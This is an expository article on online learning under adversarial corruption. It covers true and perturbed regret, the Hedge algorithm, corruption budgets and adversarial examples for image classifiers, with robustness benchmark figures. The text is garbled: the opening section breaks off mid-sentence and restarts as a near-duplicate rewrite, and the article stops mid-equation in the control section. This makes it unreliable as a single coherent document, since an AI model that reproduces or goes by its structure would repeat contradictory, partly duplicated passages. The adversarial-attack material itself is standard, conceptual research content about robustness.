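# Perturbed loss and true loss in online learning with adversarial perturbations

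## Online learning and the two regrets

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes decisions in sequence and receives some feedback after each one. For example, an advertising system shows an ad, records whether the visitor clicks, and then chooses the next ad. Classical machine learning assumes that the training data and later data come from the same distribution. Online learning can do without this assumption, and much of its theory even lets an adversary choose the losses.

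An adversary can also have a more limited role, in which each decision has a loss it would incur without interference, and the adversary changes either that loss or the input that produces it. Fake clicks on an advertisement are one example. The loss without interference is called the true loss, and the loss with it is called the perturbed loss. A learner can do well on either while doing badly on the other, and which one it should keep low depends on the application.

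### The protocol

A learner chooses among N actions over T rounds. An action may be an advertisement to show or an expert whose advice to follow. In round t, the learner chooses an action x_t before seeing any of that round's losses, then suffers a loss l_t(x_t) between 0 and 1 and receives feedback.

Feedback comes in two main kinds. With full information, the learner sees the loss l_t(x) for every action x. With bandit feedback, it sees only l_t(x_t), the loss of the action it took. Someone choosing among weather forecasters has full information, since the next day's weather shows how well each forecaster did. An advertiser choosing which ad to show a visitor has bandit feedback, since it never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on a different ad.

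Whether a total loss of 40 over 100 rounds is good or bad depends on what else was available, so the learner is judged by its regret. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes regret as a comparison with the best prediction rule in hindsight, out of a restricted set of rules. The rule or action the learner is compared with is called the comparator, and the learner's regret is its total loss minus the comparator's.

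The comparator is a single action held fixed for all T rounds, because a learner cannot in general compete with a comparator that can change its action every round. Suppose that in each round a fair coin decides which of two actions has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Any learner has an expected loss of T/2, while a comparator that picks the better action in each round after seeing the coin loses nothing. The better of the two fixed actions loses roughly T/2 minus an amount of order √T, which is close enough for a learner to compete with.

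To compete means to have sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives the usual name for such an algorithm, a "no-regret" algorithm. The name is a little misleading, because the total regret may keep growing forever.

### Hedge

A learner with a deterministic rule cannot achieve sublinear regret against an adversary who knows the rule. With two actions, the adversary predicts the learner's choice each round, gives that action loss 1, and gives the other loss 0. The learner loses T over T rounds, while one of the two actions has a total loss of at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. Learners can avoid this by randomising their choice of action.

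Hedge, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, is the standard way of doing so under full information. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. The algorithm gives every action the same weight at the start. After each round it multiplies the weight of action x by exp(−η l_t(x)), where η > 0 is a learning rate, and in the next round it picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. An action's probability therefore falls exponentially in its past total loss:

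p_t(x) ∝ exp(−η Σ_{s<t} l_s(x)).

A large η makes the algorithm move quickly to whichever action currently leads, and a small η makes it learn slowly. With η = √(8 log N / T) and losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most √(T log N / 2), where log is the natural logarithm. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states the equivalent bound for rewards. For two actions and 100 rounds, the bound is about 5.9, or 0.059 per round. For 10,000 rounds, it is ten times larger in total and ten times smaller per round.

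The bound holds for every sequence of losses, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate than √(T log N). Tuning η requires knowing T in advance, but a learner that does not know T can shrink the learning rate in proportion to √(log N / t) and keep the same order of regret. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. EXP3, a variant of Hedge that estimates the losses it did not see, has regret of order √(T N log N), which for 100 actions is ten times Hedge's rate.

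The set of actions can be infinite. Balcan, Khodak and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Learn Non-Convex Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions*, run the same algorithm over a continuous region of parameters, replacing the list of weights with a weight function and the sum with an integral.

### True loss, perturbed loss and their regrets

The same work by Balcan and colleagues has a notation that suits the whole subject. The true loss l_t(x) is the loss of action x in round t without interference. The attack function a_t(x) is the amount by which the adversary changes it. The perturbed loss is the sum of the two:

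l̃_t(x) = l_t(x) + a_t(x).

The adversary may change the loss directly, or it may alter an input, such as a few pixels of an image, and so change the loss indirectly. The "adversary" need not be a real agent. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, study a learner that receives corrupted gradients (the slopes of the loss, which many algorithms use in place of the loss itself), and they allow for outliers and mislabelled data as well as malice. Balcan and colleagues take a_t to be non-negative, so their adversary can only make actions look worse. In most work on corrupted feedback, the adversary can also make actions look better.

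Each loss has its own regret. Writing Σ for the sum over all T rounds, the true regret is

R = Σ l_t(x_t) − min_x Σ l_t(x),

and the perturbed regret is

R̃ = Σ l̃_t(x_t) − min_x Σ l̃_t(x).

The learner's total and the comparator's total both change between the first line and the second, and the comparator itself may change too. Let x* be the action with the lowest total true loss and x̃* the one with the lowest total perturbed loss. An attack that matters usually makes x* and x̃* different.

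Hedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1, so it also holds for perturbed losses that stay in that range. A learner that runs Hedge on l̃_t therefore has an expected R̃ of at most √(T log N / 2). This does not by itself bound R. With full information, the learner can compute R̃ after the last round, but it can't compute R because it never saw l_t.

### Loss suffered, loss observed, loss used for judging

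Without an adversary, the loss the learner suffers, the loss it observes, and the loss used to calculate regret are all the same. With an adversary, they can differ, and readers of the literature often get confused by assuming that they are still the same.

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which the learner suffers the true loss but observes only the perturbed loss, and it evaluates the learner on the true loss. Its example is a recommendation system where some malicious users contaminate the feedback, but the operator cares how well the system serves the other users. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) also evaluates the learner on the true loss, for ranked lists of items with fake clicks.

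Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, judges the learner on the perturbed loss instead, and gives a test for deciding between the two. If the adversary corrupts the experts' predictions themselves, a learner who follows an expert really does act on a corrupted prediction and bears the result, so the perturbed loss is the right one. If the adversary corrupts only what the learner observes, the true loss is. The test seems sound to me as far as it goes, though

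## Online learning and the two regrets

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a learner makes a sequence of decisions, with some feedback after each. For example, an advertising system shows an ad, records whether the visitor clicks, and then chooses the next ad. Classical machine learning assumes that training data and later data come from the same distribution. Online learning can do without that assumption, and much of its theory instead lets an adversary pick the losses.

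An adversary can also have a more limited role. Each decision has a loss it would incur without interference, and the adversary changes that loss or the input that produces it, for example by faking clicks on an advertisement. The learner can then be scored on the losses without interference (the true loss) or with it (the perturbed loss), and it can do well on either while doing badly on the other. Which one it should keep low depends on the application.

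### The protocol

In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of N actions, such as which advertisement to show or which expert's advice to follow. In round t it chooses an action x_t before seeing any of that round's losses, then suffers a loss l_t(x_t) between 0 and 1 and receives feedback.

Feedback comes in two main kinds. With full information, the learner sees l_t(x) for every action x. With bandit feedback, it sees only l_t(x_t), the loss of the action it took. Someone choosing among weather forecasters has full information, because they can check every forecast against the next day's weather. An advertiser choosing which ad to show has bandit feedback, because they can't find out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different ad.

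A total loss of 40 over 100 rounds may be good or bad, depending on the losses the other actions would have incurred. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of a comparator, the rule or action it is compared with. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes regret as a comparison with the best prediction rule in hindsight, out of a restricted set of rules.

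The comparator is a single action, the same for all T rounds, because a learner cannot in general compete with the best action in each round. Suppose a fair coin decides in every round which of two actions has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Any learner has an expected loss of T/2, while someone who chose after seeing each coin flip would lose nothing. The better of the two fixed actions loses roughly T/2 minus an amount of order √T, which is close enough for a learner to compete with.

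An algorithm competes if it has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) uses the usual name for such an algorithm, "no-regret", which is a little misleading because the total regret may still grow forever.

### Hedge

A learner must randomise to achieve sublinear regret against an adversary who knows its rule. If the rule is deterministic and there are two actions, the adversary can predict the learner's action in each round, give it loss 1, and give the other loss 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T, but one of the two actions has lost at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2.

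Hedge, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, is the standard way of doing so under full information. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. The algorithm gives every action the same weight at the start. After each round it multiplies the weight of action x by exp(−η l_t(x)), where η > 0 is a learning rate, and in the next round it picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. An action's probability therefore falls exponentially in its past total loss:

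p_t(x) ∝ exp(−η Σ_{s<t} l_s(x)).

A large η makes the algorithm shift quickly to whichever action currently leads, while a small η makes it learn slowly. With η = √(8 log N / T) and losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most √(T log N / 2), where log is the natural logarithm. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states the equivalent bound for rewards. For two actions and 100 rounds, the bound is about 5.9, or 0.059 per round. For 10,000 rounds, it is about 59, or 0.0059 per round.

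The bound holds for every sequence of losses, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than √(T log N). This tuning of η requires knowing T in advance, but a learner that does not know T can set η in proportion to √(log N / t) in round t and keep the same order of regret. Under bandit feedback, EXP3, a variant of Hedge that estimates the unobserved losses, has a regret bound of order √(T N log N), which is ten times larger when there are 100 actions.

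The same algorithm can run over a continuous region of parameters instead of a finite list of actions. In *Learning-to-Learn Non-Convex Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions*, Balcan, Khodak and colleagues (2021) do this by replacing the list of weights with a weight function and the sum with an integral.

### True loss, perturbed loss and their regrets

Balcan and colleagues also have a notation that suits the whole subject (they write m for the number of rounds). The true loss l_t(x) is the loss of action x in round t without interference. The attack function a_t(x) is the amount by which the adversary changes it. The perturbed loss is the sum of the two:

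l̃_t(x) = l_t(x) + a_t(x).

The adversary may change the loss directly, or it may do so indirectly by altering an input, such as a few pixels of an image. The perturbation need not be deliberate. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) studies a learner that receives corrupted gradients (the slopes of the loss, which many algorithms use in place of the loss itself), where the corruption can come from outliers or mislabelled data as well as malice. Balcan and colleagues take a_t to be non-negative, so their adversary can only make actions look worse, whereas other models of corrupted feedback also let the adversary make actions look better.

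Each loss has its own regret. Writing Σ for the sum over all T rounds, the true regret is

R = Σ l_t(x_t) − min_x Σ l_t(x),

and the perturbed regret is

R̃ = Σ l̃_t(x_t) − min_x Σ l̃_t(x).

The learner's total loss and the comparator's both change between the first line and the second, and the comparator may become a different action. Let x* be the action with the lowest total true loss and x̃* the one with the lowest total perturbed loss. The most harmful attacks are usually those that make x̃* differ from x*.

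Hedge's guarantee holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, including perturbed ones. A learner that runs Hedge on l̃_t therefore has an expected R̃ of at most √(T log N / 2), however large the attack. This does not yet bound R. With full information, the learner can compute R̃ after the last round, but it cannot compute R because it never saw l_t.

### Loss suffered, loss observed, loss used for judging

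Without an adversary, the learner observes the same loss it suffers, and the regret is computed from that loss. An adversary can make the observed loss, the suffered loss and the loss used in the regret differ, and readers who assume they always match will misread a good part of the literature.

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) defines regret by the true loss, which the learner suffers but does not observe. The learner sees only the perturbed loss. The paper's example is a recommendation system in which some malicious users contaminate the feedback, but the operator cares how well the system serves everybody else. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) makes the same choice for ranked lists of items whose clicks an adversary can corrupt.

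In *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, Ito (2021) defines regret with the perturbed loss rather than the true loss, and suggests choosing between them based on what the adversary corrupts. If the adversary corrupts the experts' predictions themselves, a learner who follows an expert acts on a corrupted prediction and incurs the resulting loss, so regret should use the perturbed loss. If the adversary corrupts only what the learner observes, regret should use the true loss.

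This test chooses the regret by the loss the learner suffers, which is not always the loss it should be judged on. For example, a website paid per click may earn real money from a fake click, so it both observes and collects the perturbed reward. Yet Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, argue that regret on perturbed rewards is the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, because performance on the fake part does not matter. They also mention the option of computing regret over only the uncorrupted rounds. Their main results use each action's mean true reward, because in their model, as in that of Amir and colleagues, the true values come from a fixed probability distribution. Regret computed from means is called pseudo-regret.

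In Balcan and colleagues' setting, the learner suffers both losses but observes only the perturbed one, and they bound both regrets. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) measures regret on the perturbed data and notes that Amir and colleagues do not. Two bounds for "regret under corruption" may therefore bound different quantities, so one has to check how regret is defined in each case before comparing them.

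The term "follow the perturbed leader" can also cause confusion, because the perturbation in this method comes from the learner, not the adversary. The learner adds random noise to its running totals before picking the best action. *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (2026) builds on this method, which is Hannan's.

### An example with 100 rounds

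Consider an example with T = 100 rounds and two actions, where A has a true loss of 0.2 in every round and B has 0.5. The true totals are 20 for A and 50 for B. The adversary adds 0.6 to A's loss in 60 of the rounds, which raises A's total to 20 + 60 × 0.6 = 56 and leaves B's at 50. So the best action is A under the true losses but B under the perturbed losses.

| Learner | Total true loss | Total perturbed loss | R | R̃ |
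|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 20 | 56 | 0 | 6 |
| Always plays B | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Plays B in the 60 attacked rounds, A in the other 40 | 38 | 38 | 18 | −12 |
| Hedge on perturbed losses, attacked rounds first (expected values) | 46.2 | 52.1 | 26.2 | 2.1 |

Always playing B gives zero regret on the perturbed losses (R̃) but a regret of 30 on the true losses (R). Always playing A gives zero regret on the true losses and a small positive regret on the perturbed ones. If the number of rounds T increases and the proportions stay the same, a learner that always plays B keeps R̃ = 0, while its true regret grows linearly, as R = 0.3T.

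The learner in the third row is assumed to have a list of the rounds the adversary will attack. By switching actions between rounds, it gets a lower total perturbed loss than either fixed action, so its regret on the perturbed losses is negative. Its true regret is still 18 because, in the attacked rounds, it avoids the action with the lower true loss.

Hedge has no such advance information. With the learning rate from the formula above, about 0.24, it guarantees R̃ ≤ 5.9, and its actual R̃ is lower. The algorithm works as designed, but B leads on perturbed losses from the first round to the last, so Hedge plays A in only about 13 of the 100 rounds on average. Without the attack, its true regret would have been about 3.

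Over the 40 clean rounds alone, A loses 8 and B loses 20, so the learner that always plays B has a regret of 12.

### From one regret to the other

The two regrets are not free to wander apart without limit. Since l_t = l̃_t − a_t, the true regret is

R = Σ l_t(x_t) − Σ l_t(x*) = [Σ l̃_t(x_t) − Σ l̃_t(x*)] + Σ a_t(x*) − Σ a_t(x_t).

The square bracket compares the learner with x* on the perturbed losses. Perturbed regret compares it with x̃*, whose perturbed total is at most that of x*, so the bracket is no larger than R̃. Hence

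R ≤ R̃ + Σ a_t(x*) − Σ a_t(x_t).

True regret is at most perturbed regret plus the loss the adversary added to the best action, minus the loss it added to the actions the learner took. For the learner that always plays B, R̃ = 0 and the adversary added 36 to A and nothing to B, so the inequality gives R ≤ 36. The true regret is 30. The bound is 6 higher because the adversary added 6 more to A than it needed to make the two perturbed totals equal.

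Exchanging the roles of the two losses gives the mirror image,

R̃ ≤ R + Σ a_t(x_t) − Σ a_t(x̃*).

For the learner that always plays A this reads R̃ ≤ 0 + 36 − 0, against an actual value of 6.

Both inequalities depend on which actions the learner took. To get a statement that does not, define the corruption budget as the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's loss:

C = Σ max_x |a_t(x)|.

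Whatever actions one follows from round to round, the total of a_t along the way lies between −C and C. Each inequality contains the difference of two such totals, and so

|R − R̃| ≤ 2C.

Amir and colleagues prove one side of this relation as a step in their analysis, for the case where the comparator is the action with the lowest mean true loss. Ito states the two-sided version for regret in expectation. A similar relation holds in a related problem, where a learner tries to infer an agent's goals from its choices and the agent sometimes chooses badly. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) defines C as the number of bad choices and finds that regret against the choices the agent should have made exceeds regret against its actual choices by at most O(C).

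The factor 2 is tight. In the example C is 36, but an adversary could do the same damage with C = 15 by adding 0.15 to A's loss and subtracting 0.15 from B's in every round, so that both have a perturbed loss of 0.35. A learner that always plays B then has R̃ = 0 and R = 30, which is 2C. If the adversary can only raise losses, its total perturbations all lie between 0 and C, so the two regrets differ by at most C.

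If C grows more slowly than T, sublinear regret on either loss therefore implies sublinear regret on the other. It is harder to determine how small a learner can make each regret for a given C. If C grows in proportion to T, as it does when the example continues with the same proportions, R̃ can be zero while R grows linearly, as happens for the learner that always plays B.

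## How a small change to an input produces a large change in loss

The corruption budget C adds up changes in loss, but many adversaries cannot change the loss directly. They can only alter an input, such as an image that the learner has to classify. With image classifiers, even tiny alterations often produce a large C, because an alteration too faint for a person to notice can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, an adversary that does this in each of T rounds has C = T.

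Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for deep neural networks in 2014. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that does not depend on the network being deep, because a weighted sum with enough terms has the same weakness.

### A weighted sum with 150,528 terms

A digital photograph usually stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Classifiers typically rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so the smallest change the file can record is 1/255. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Since x already stands for an action, let u be the image and u_i its i-th number.

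A very simple classifier for telling dogs from cats gives each number a weight w_i and computes the score w·u = Σ w_i u_i. It answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose the adversary may change each number by at most ε and wants the score to fall. It subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total fall is

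ε Σ |w_i|.

No other permitted change lowers the score more. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, their sizes sum to about 1,505, and the score falls by about 5.9 when ε = 1/255.

Suppose the image shows a dog and has a score of 2. The margin m is the score with its sign set so that positive values favour the correct answer, so here m = 2. The logistic loss, a smooth measure of error that classifiers are often trained to minimise, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Before the attack, the loss is about 0.13 and the probability of "dog" is 88%. After the attack, the margin is −3.9, the loss is 3.9 and the probability of "dog" is 2%, although no number in the image has changed by more than one level out of 255.

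Random noise of the same size has little effect on the score because most of the changes cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input number moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015. The attack moves the score nearly 400 times as far because its effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. This is why a classifier can cope well with a grainy photograph and still fail on an adversarial example that looks cleaner. For the same reason, large images are easier to attack, other things being equal. On a 32 × 32 image, with weights of the same average size, the same ε would move the score by only 0.12.

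An ℓ∞ limit, the kind most experiments use, caps the change to each number separately, but the total change can still be large. In the example, the 150,528 changes of 1/255 add up to about 590.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network has no single weight for each number in the image, but it does have a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases. An attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights. This gives the gradient-sign step,

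u′ = u + ε sign(∇_u L(u)),

where L(u) is the classifier's loss on the image with its correct label. For the linear classifier above, this is exactly the worst permitted change. For a network it is only a first guess, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a little further away.

Projected gradient ascent improves on the guess by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. If a step takes a number more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The literature calls this method PGD, for projected gradient *descent*, even though the attacker is increasing the loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses typical settings, with a limit of 8/255, steps of a tenth of the limit, and either 20 or 100 steps. Twenty steps can move a number across the whole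 permitted range, from ε below its original value to ε above.

Attackers usually care about the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, but it has no slope to follow, so they increase a smooth loss instead. If the adversary in the dog example alters the numbers one at a time, the logistic loss rises steadily from the start, while the zero-one loss stays at 0 until the score crosses zero, after about 51,000 alterations, and then jumps to 1. The remaining 99,000 alterations make the classifier more confident in its mistake without changing the zero-one loss. An image close enough to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches, can have a true loss of 0 and a perturbed loss of 1, however small the alteration. The jumps also matter when the learner chooses from a continuous range of classifiers. In that setting, Balcan and colleagues require the jumps to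 be dispersed, meaning not crowded into any small region.

A better attack may succeed where another fails, so researchers have often overestimated the robustness of their classifiers. The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of projected gradient ascent with different losses, a third searches for a nearby decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail. The resulting accuracy is still an upper bound on its accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

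### Two routes to a changed loss

A classifier's loss depends on its prediction and the correct label, and a small change to the input can alter either. Suppose a bank's software reads a handwritten 1 on a cheque. A fraudster might add a speckle too faint for any clerk to notice that makes the software read 7, although the correct label is still 1. Or the fraudster might add a short pen stroke that turns the 1 into a 7 for any human reader, so the correct label becomes 7 while the software still reads 1. Either change raises the loss from 0 to 1. If the prediction and the label both change to 7, the loss stays at 0.

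Most research concerns small changes to an input, such as added speckle, that change the network's output but not the true label. Balcan and colleagues instead introduce their setting with an adversary that makes a small change to an image, as a pen stroke might, and so changes its true label. The network's output stays the same and no longer matches that label.

Adversarial perturbations can flip almost all of an ordinary classifier's correct predictions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attacked a standard image classifier, ViT-S/16, with 40 steps of projected gradient ascent. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% on unaltered images to 55.4%, 24.6%, 10.2% and 1.0% at four different attack limits.

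The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on attacked images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four classifiers trained this way. The test used 1,000 random images from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and allowed each number in an image to change by up to 4/255.

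| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 100-step PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Average zero-one loss added by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 0.288 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 0.250 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 0.187 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 0.174 |

AutoAttack causes errors on a further 1.6 to 4.3 images per hundred that survive PGD. The last column is the first accuracy minus the third, written as a loss. The attack makes Swin-L misclassify about 17 more images in a hundred, and ResNet-101 about 29 more. The classifiers' designs do not explain all of this difference, since ResNet-101 was also trained on a shorter schedule than the other three.

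Changed labels are harder to study, because only people can judge whether the correct label has changed. Reznik and colleagues ran a relevant experiment using the same four classifiers. They took two classifiers at a time, assigned each a different class, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", and searched for an image that each would confidently place in its assigned class. An image generator produced the candidates, and an evolutionary search repeatedly adjusted the generator's inputs to increase the disagreement. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

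The four classifiers matched individual participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make them disagree with another classifier. The average had to be about 50%, because a participant who agreed with one of the two classifiers necessarily disagreed with the other. The figures show only that none of the four consistently matched participants' choices better than its rivals did. A fairer test uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They matched participants' choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

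So people and robust classifiers draw the boundary between classes in different places. The pen-stroke attack depends on such a difference, because the image must cross the human boundary without crossing the classifier's. The experiment does not carry out this attack, because it generates new images instead of making small changes to old ones. Other researchers have carried it out, using small changes that altered the class people assigned but not the predictions of certifiably robust classifiers. In these cases, the certificate correctly guaranteed that the prediction would not change, although the prediction should have changed.

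### The robust loss

The robust loss of a classifier is the worst loss it suffers over all permitted perturbations of an input. If S(u) is the set of permitted versions of the image u, including u itself, and y is the correct label of u, then the robust loss of a classifier h is

max over u′ in S(u) of loss(h(u′), y).

The linear dog classifier's robust logistic loss is 3.9, the loss that the attack produced. Researchers usually can't calculate the maximum loss exactly for a deep network, so they use attacks to find a lower bound.

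Adversarial training aims to minimize a classifier's average robust loss. As *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it, each training step first attacks the current classifier and then updates it on the resulting images instead of the originals. This usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) uses a more general definition that needs no measure of distance between inputs. Each input has a list of at most k permitted corruptions, and the learner has access to the list during training. This suits cases such as spam, where a spammer's rewordings of a message have no natural ℓ∞ size. The number of training examples that suffices in the paper's analysis grows in proportion to k log k, so a longer list of corruptions makes learning only moderately harder.

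The training method comes from online learning. For each training example, a simulated adversary keeps weights over the permitted corruptions, much as Hedge keeps weights over actions, and shifts weight towards those that fool the learner. In each round, the learner responds with the classifier that has the lowest weighted error. The final predictor picks one of these classifiers at random, which can greatly reduce the robust loss. Suppose one corruption fools h₁ and another fools h₂, but none fools both. Each classifier has a robust zero-one loss of 1, while an even mixture has a robust loss of 1/2, provided the adversary must choose the corruption before the random draw.

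The robust loss uses the original input's label, so it accounts for changes in the prediction but not in the correct label. It can even be higher for software that gives the right answer. If S(u) is large enough to include the cheque with the added pen stroke, software that correctly reads 7 has a robust loss of 1, because the original label was the digit 1, and software that misses the stroke has a robust loss of 0. A low robust loss is therefore desirable only if the permitted changes do not alter the correct label. This is a safe assumption for most photographs when each number can change by at most 1/255, but it becomes less safe as the limit grows.

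### From an altered image to an attack function

In the online version of the problem, the learner's actions are classifiers, which the theory often calls hypotheses. In round t the learner chooses a classifier h, and the adversary replaces the image u_t with u′_t. The attack function is then the loss of h on the altered image minus its loss on the original:

a_t(h) = loss(h(u′_t), y_t) − loss(h(u_t), y_t).

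If the alteration also changes the correct label, the new label replaces y_t in the first term.

The adversary makes one change to one image, but a_t takes a different value for each classifier because the change affects each one's score differently. Suppose three linear classifiers have weights of ±0.01 and all give the dog image a margin of 2. The adversary aims its attack at h₁, so the change to each input value lowers h₁'s score. That change also lowers another classifier's score if its corresponding weight has the same sign as h₁'s, and raises it if the signs differ.

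| Classifier | Weights with the same sign as in h₁ | Margin after attack | True loss | Perturbed loss | a_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 100% | −3.9 | 0.13 | 3.92 | +3.80 |
| h₂ | 60% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.37 | +0.24 |
| h₃ | 40% | 3.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.09 |

All three classifiers have a robust loss of 3.92, since the adversary could have aimed at any of them, but only h₁ incurs that loss. With zero-one loss, the attack function is 1 for h₁ and 0 for the other two. The robust loss measures how badly each classifier would do against an attack made for it, while the perturbed losses in a given round all come from the same altered image. If the correct label stays the same, no classifier's perturbed loss can exceed its robust loss, but most may be well below it.

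Attias and colleagues lay this out as a matrix with a row for each permitted version of the input and a column for each classifier. An entry is 1 if the classifier gets that version wrong and 0 otherwise. The adversary picks a row, which gives the perturbed losses of all the classifiers. The largest entry in a column is that classifier's robust loss. The attack function is the chosen row minus the row for the unaltered input.

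Negative values like the one for h₃ can also occur outside this example, because an attack on one classifier can make another more confident in the right answer or correct its mistake. Attacks on inputs therefore do not always satisfy Balcan and colleagues' assumption that a_t is never negative. A changed label also has mixed effects. If the pen stroke changes no predictions, each classifier that read the digit as a 1 becomes wrong, and each that had misread the original as a 7 becomes right.

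An attack changes regret only through these differences between classifiers. If it added the same amount to every classifier's loss, the learner's total and the comparator's would rise equally, and R̃ would equal R. This would be true even if the attack broke every classifier in every round, so a learner could have no regret and still be useless. The corruption budget does not reflect these differences because it counts only the largest change in each round. With zero-one loss, breaking one classifier in a round uses as much budget as breaking all of them. A faint attack that breaks some classifier in every round therefore gives C = T, which makes the bound |R − R̃| ≤ 2C uninformative even though the two regrets may be close.

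### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of images a classifier still gets right under attack. If the attack finds the worst case, robust accuracy equals one minus the classifier's average robust zero-one loss. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares classifiers on this measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, it permits changes of up to 8/255. Its leading classifier, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), gets 93.68% of unaltered images right and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

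Another entry on the leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%, which is a good reason to be cautious about small differences near the top. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so RobustBench does not include all later work. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8/255.

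Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The best known result for it on RobustBench is 42.66%, again at 8/255, from a classifier with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images.

On ImageNet, the usual limit on the perturbation is 4/255. Bunzel reports that the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench is 62.12%, close to the 62.3% for Swin-L in the table above. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack. Its abstract does not state the limit, so the nine-point improvement is real only if the paper also used 4/255.

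Some of the progress may also be less general than it looks. Many of the best classifiers are trained on large numbers of synthetic images, and the CIFAR-10 leader uses 300 million. Pan, Tang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that such images can closely resemble the test images, which may inflate the scores.

Even if the scores are taken at face value, the attack makes the top CIFAR-10 classifier get about 20 more images wrong in every 100. If a learner had this classifier among its actions and saw similar images in every round, an adversary could add about 0.2T to the classifier's total loss. The corruption budget would then grow in proportion to T, even though no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255.

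## The case for minimising the perturbed loss

When the corruption budget grows in proportion to T, a learner may have to favour one loss over the other. The case for the perturbed loss is that it is often the only loss anybody suffers, as in Ito's example of an expert whose prediction is itself corrupted. Similarly, if a gust of wind blows a drone off course, its operator suffers the perturbed loss, while the true loss is what the loss would have been without the gust.

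Perturbed regret is also easier to keep small. Hedge's bound on it holds for attacks of any size, and Ito's bound for partly random losses grows only with the square root of the corruption budget. But this advantage matters only if perturbed regret is the right quantity to minimise, so the argument depends on problems in which the perturbation actually changes what happens. The control of physical systems is a well-developed example.

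### Steering through disturbances

Suppose a drone has to hover above a marker while the wind pushes it about. Its position relative to the marker at the start of round t is the state s_t, and the learner's action x_t is a push from the motors. (Control theorists usually write x for the state and u for the action.) The next state is

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B x_t + w_t,

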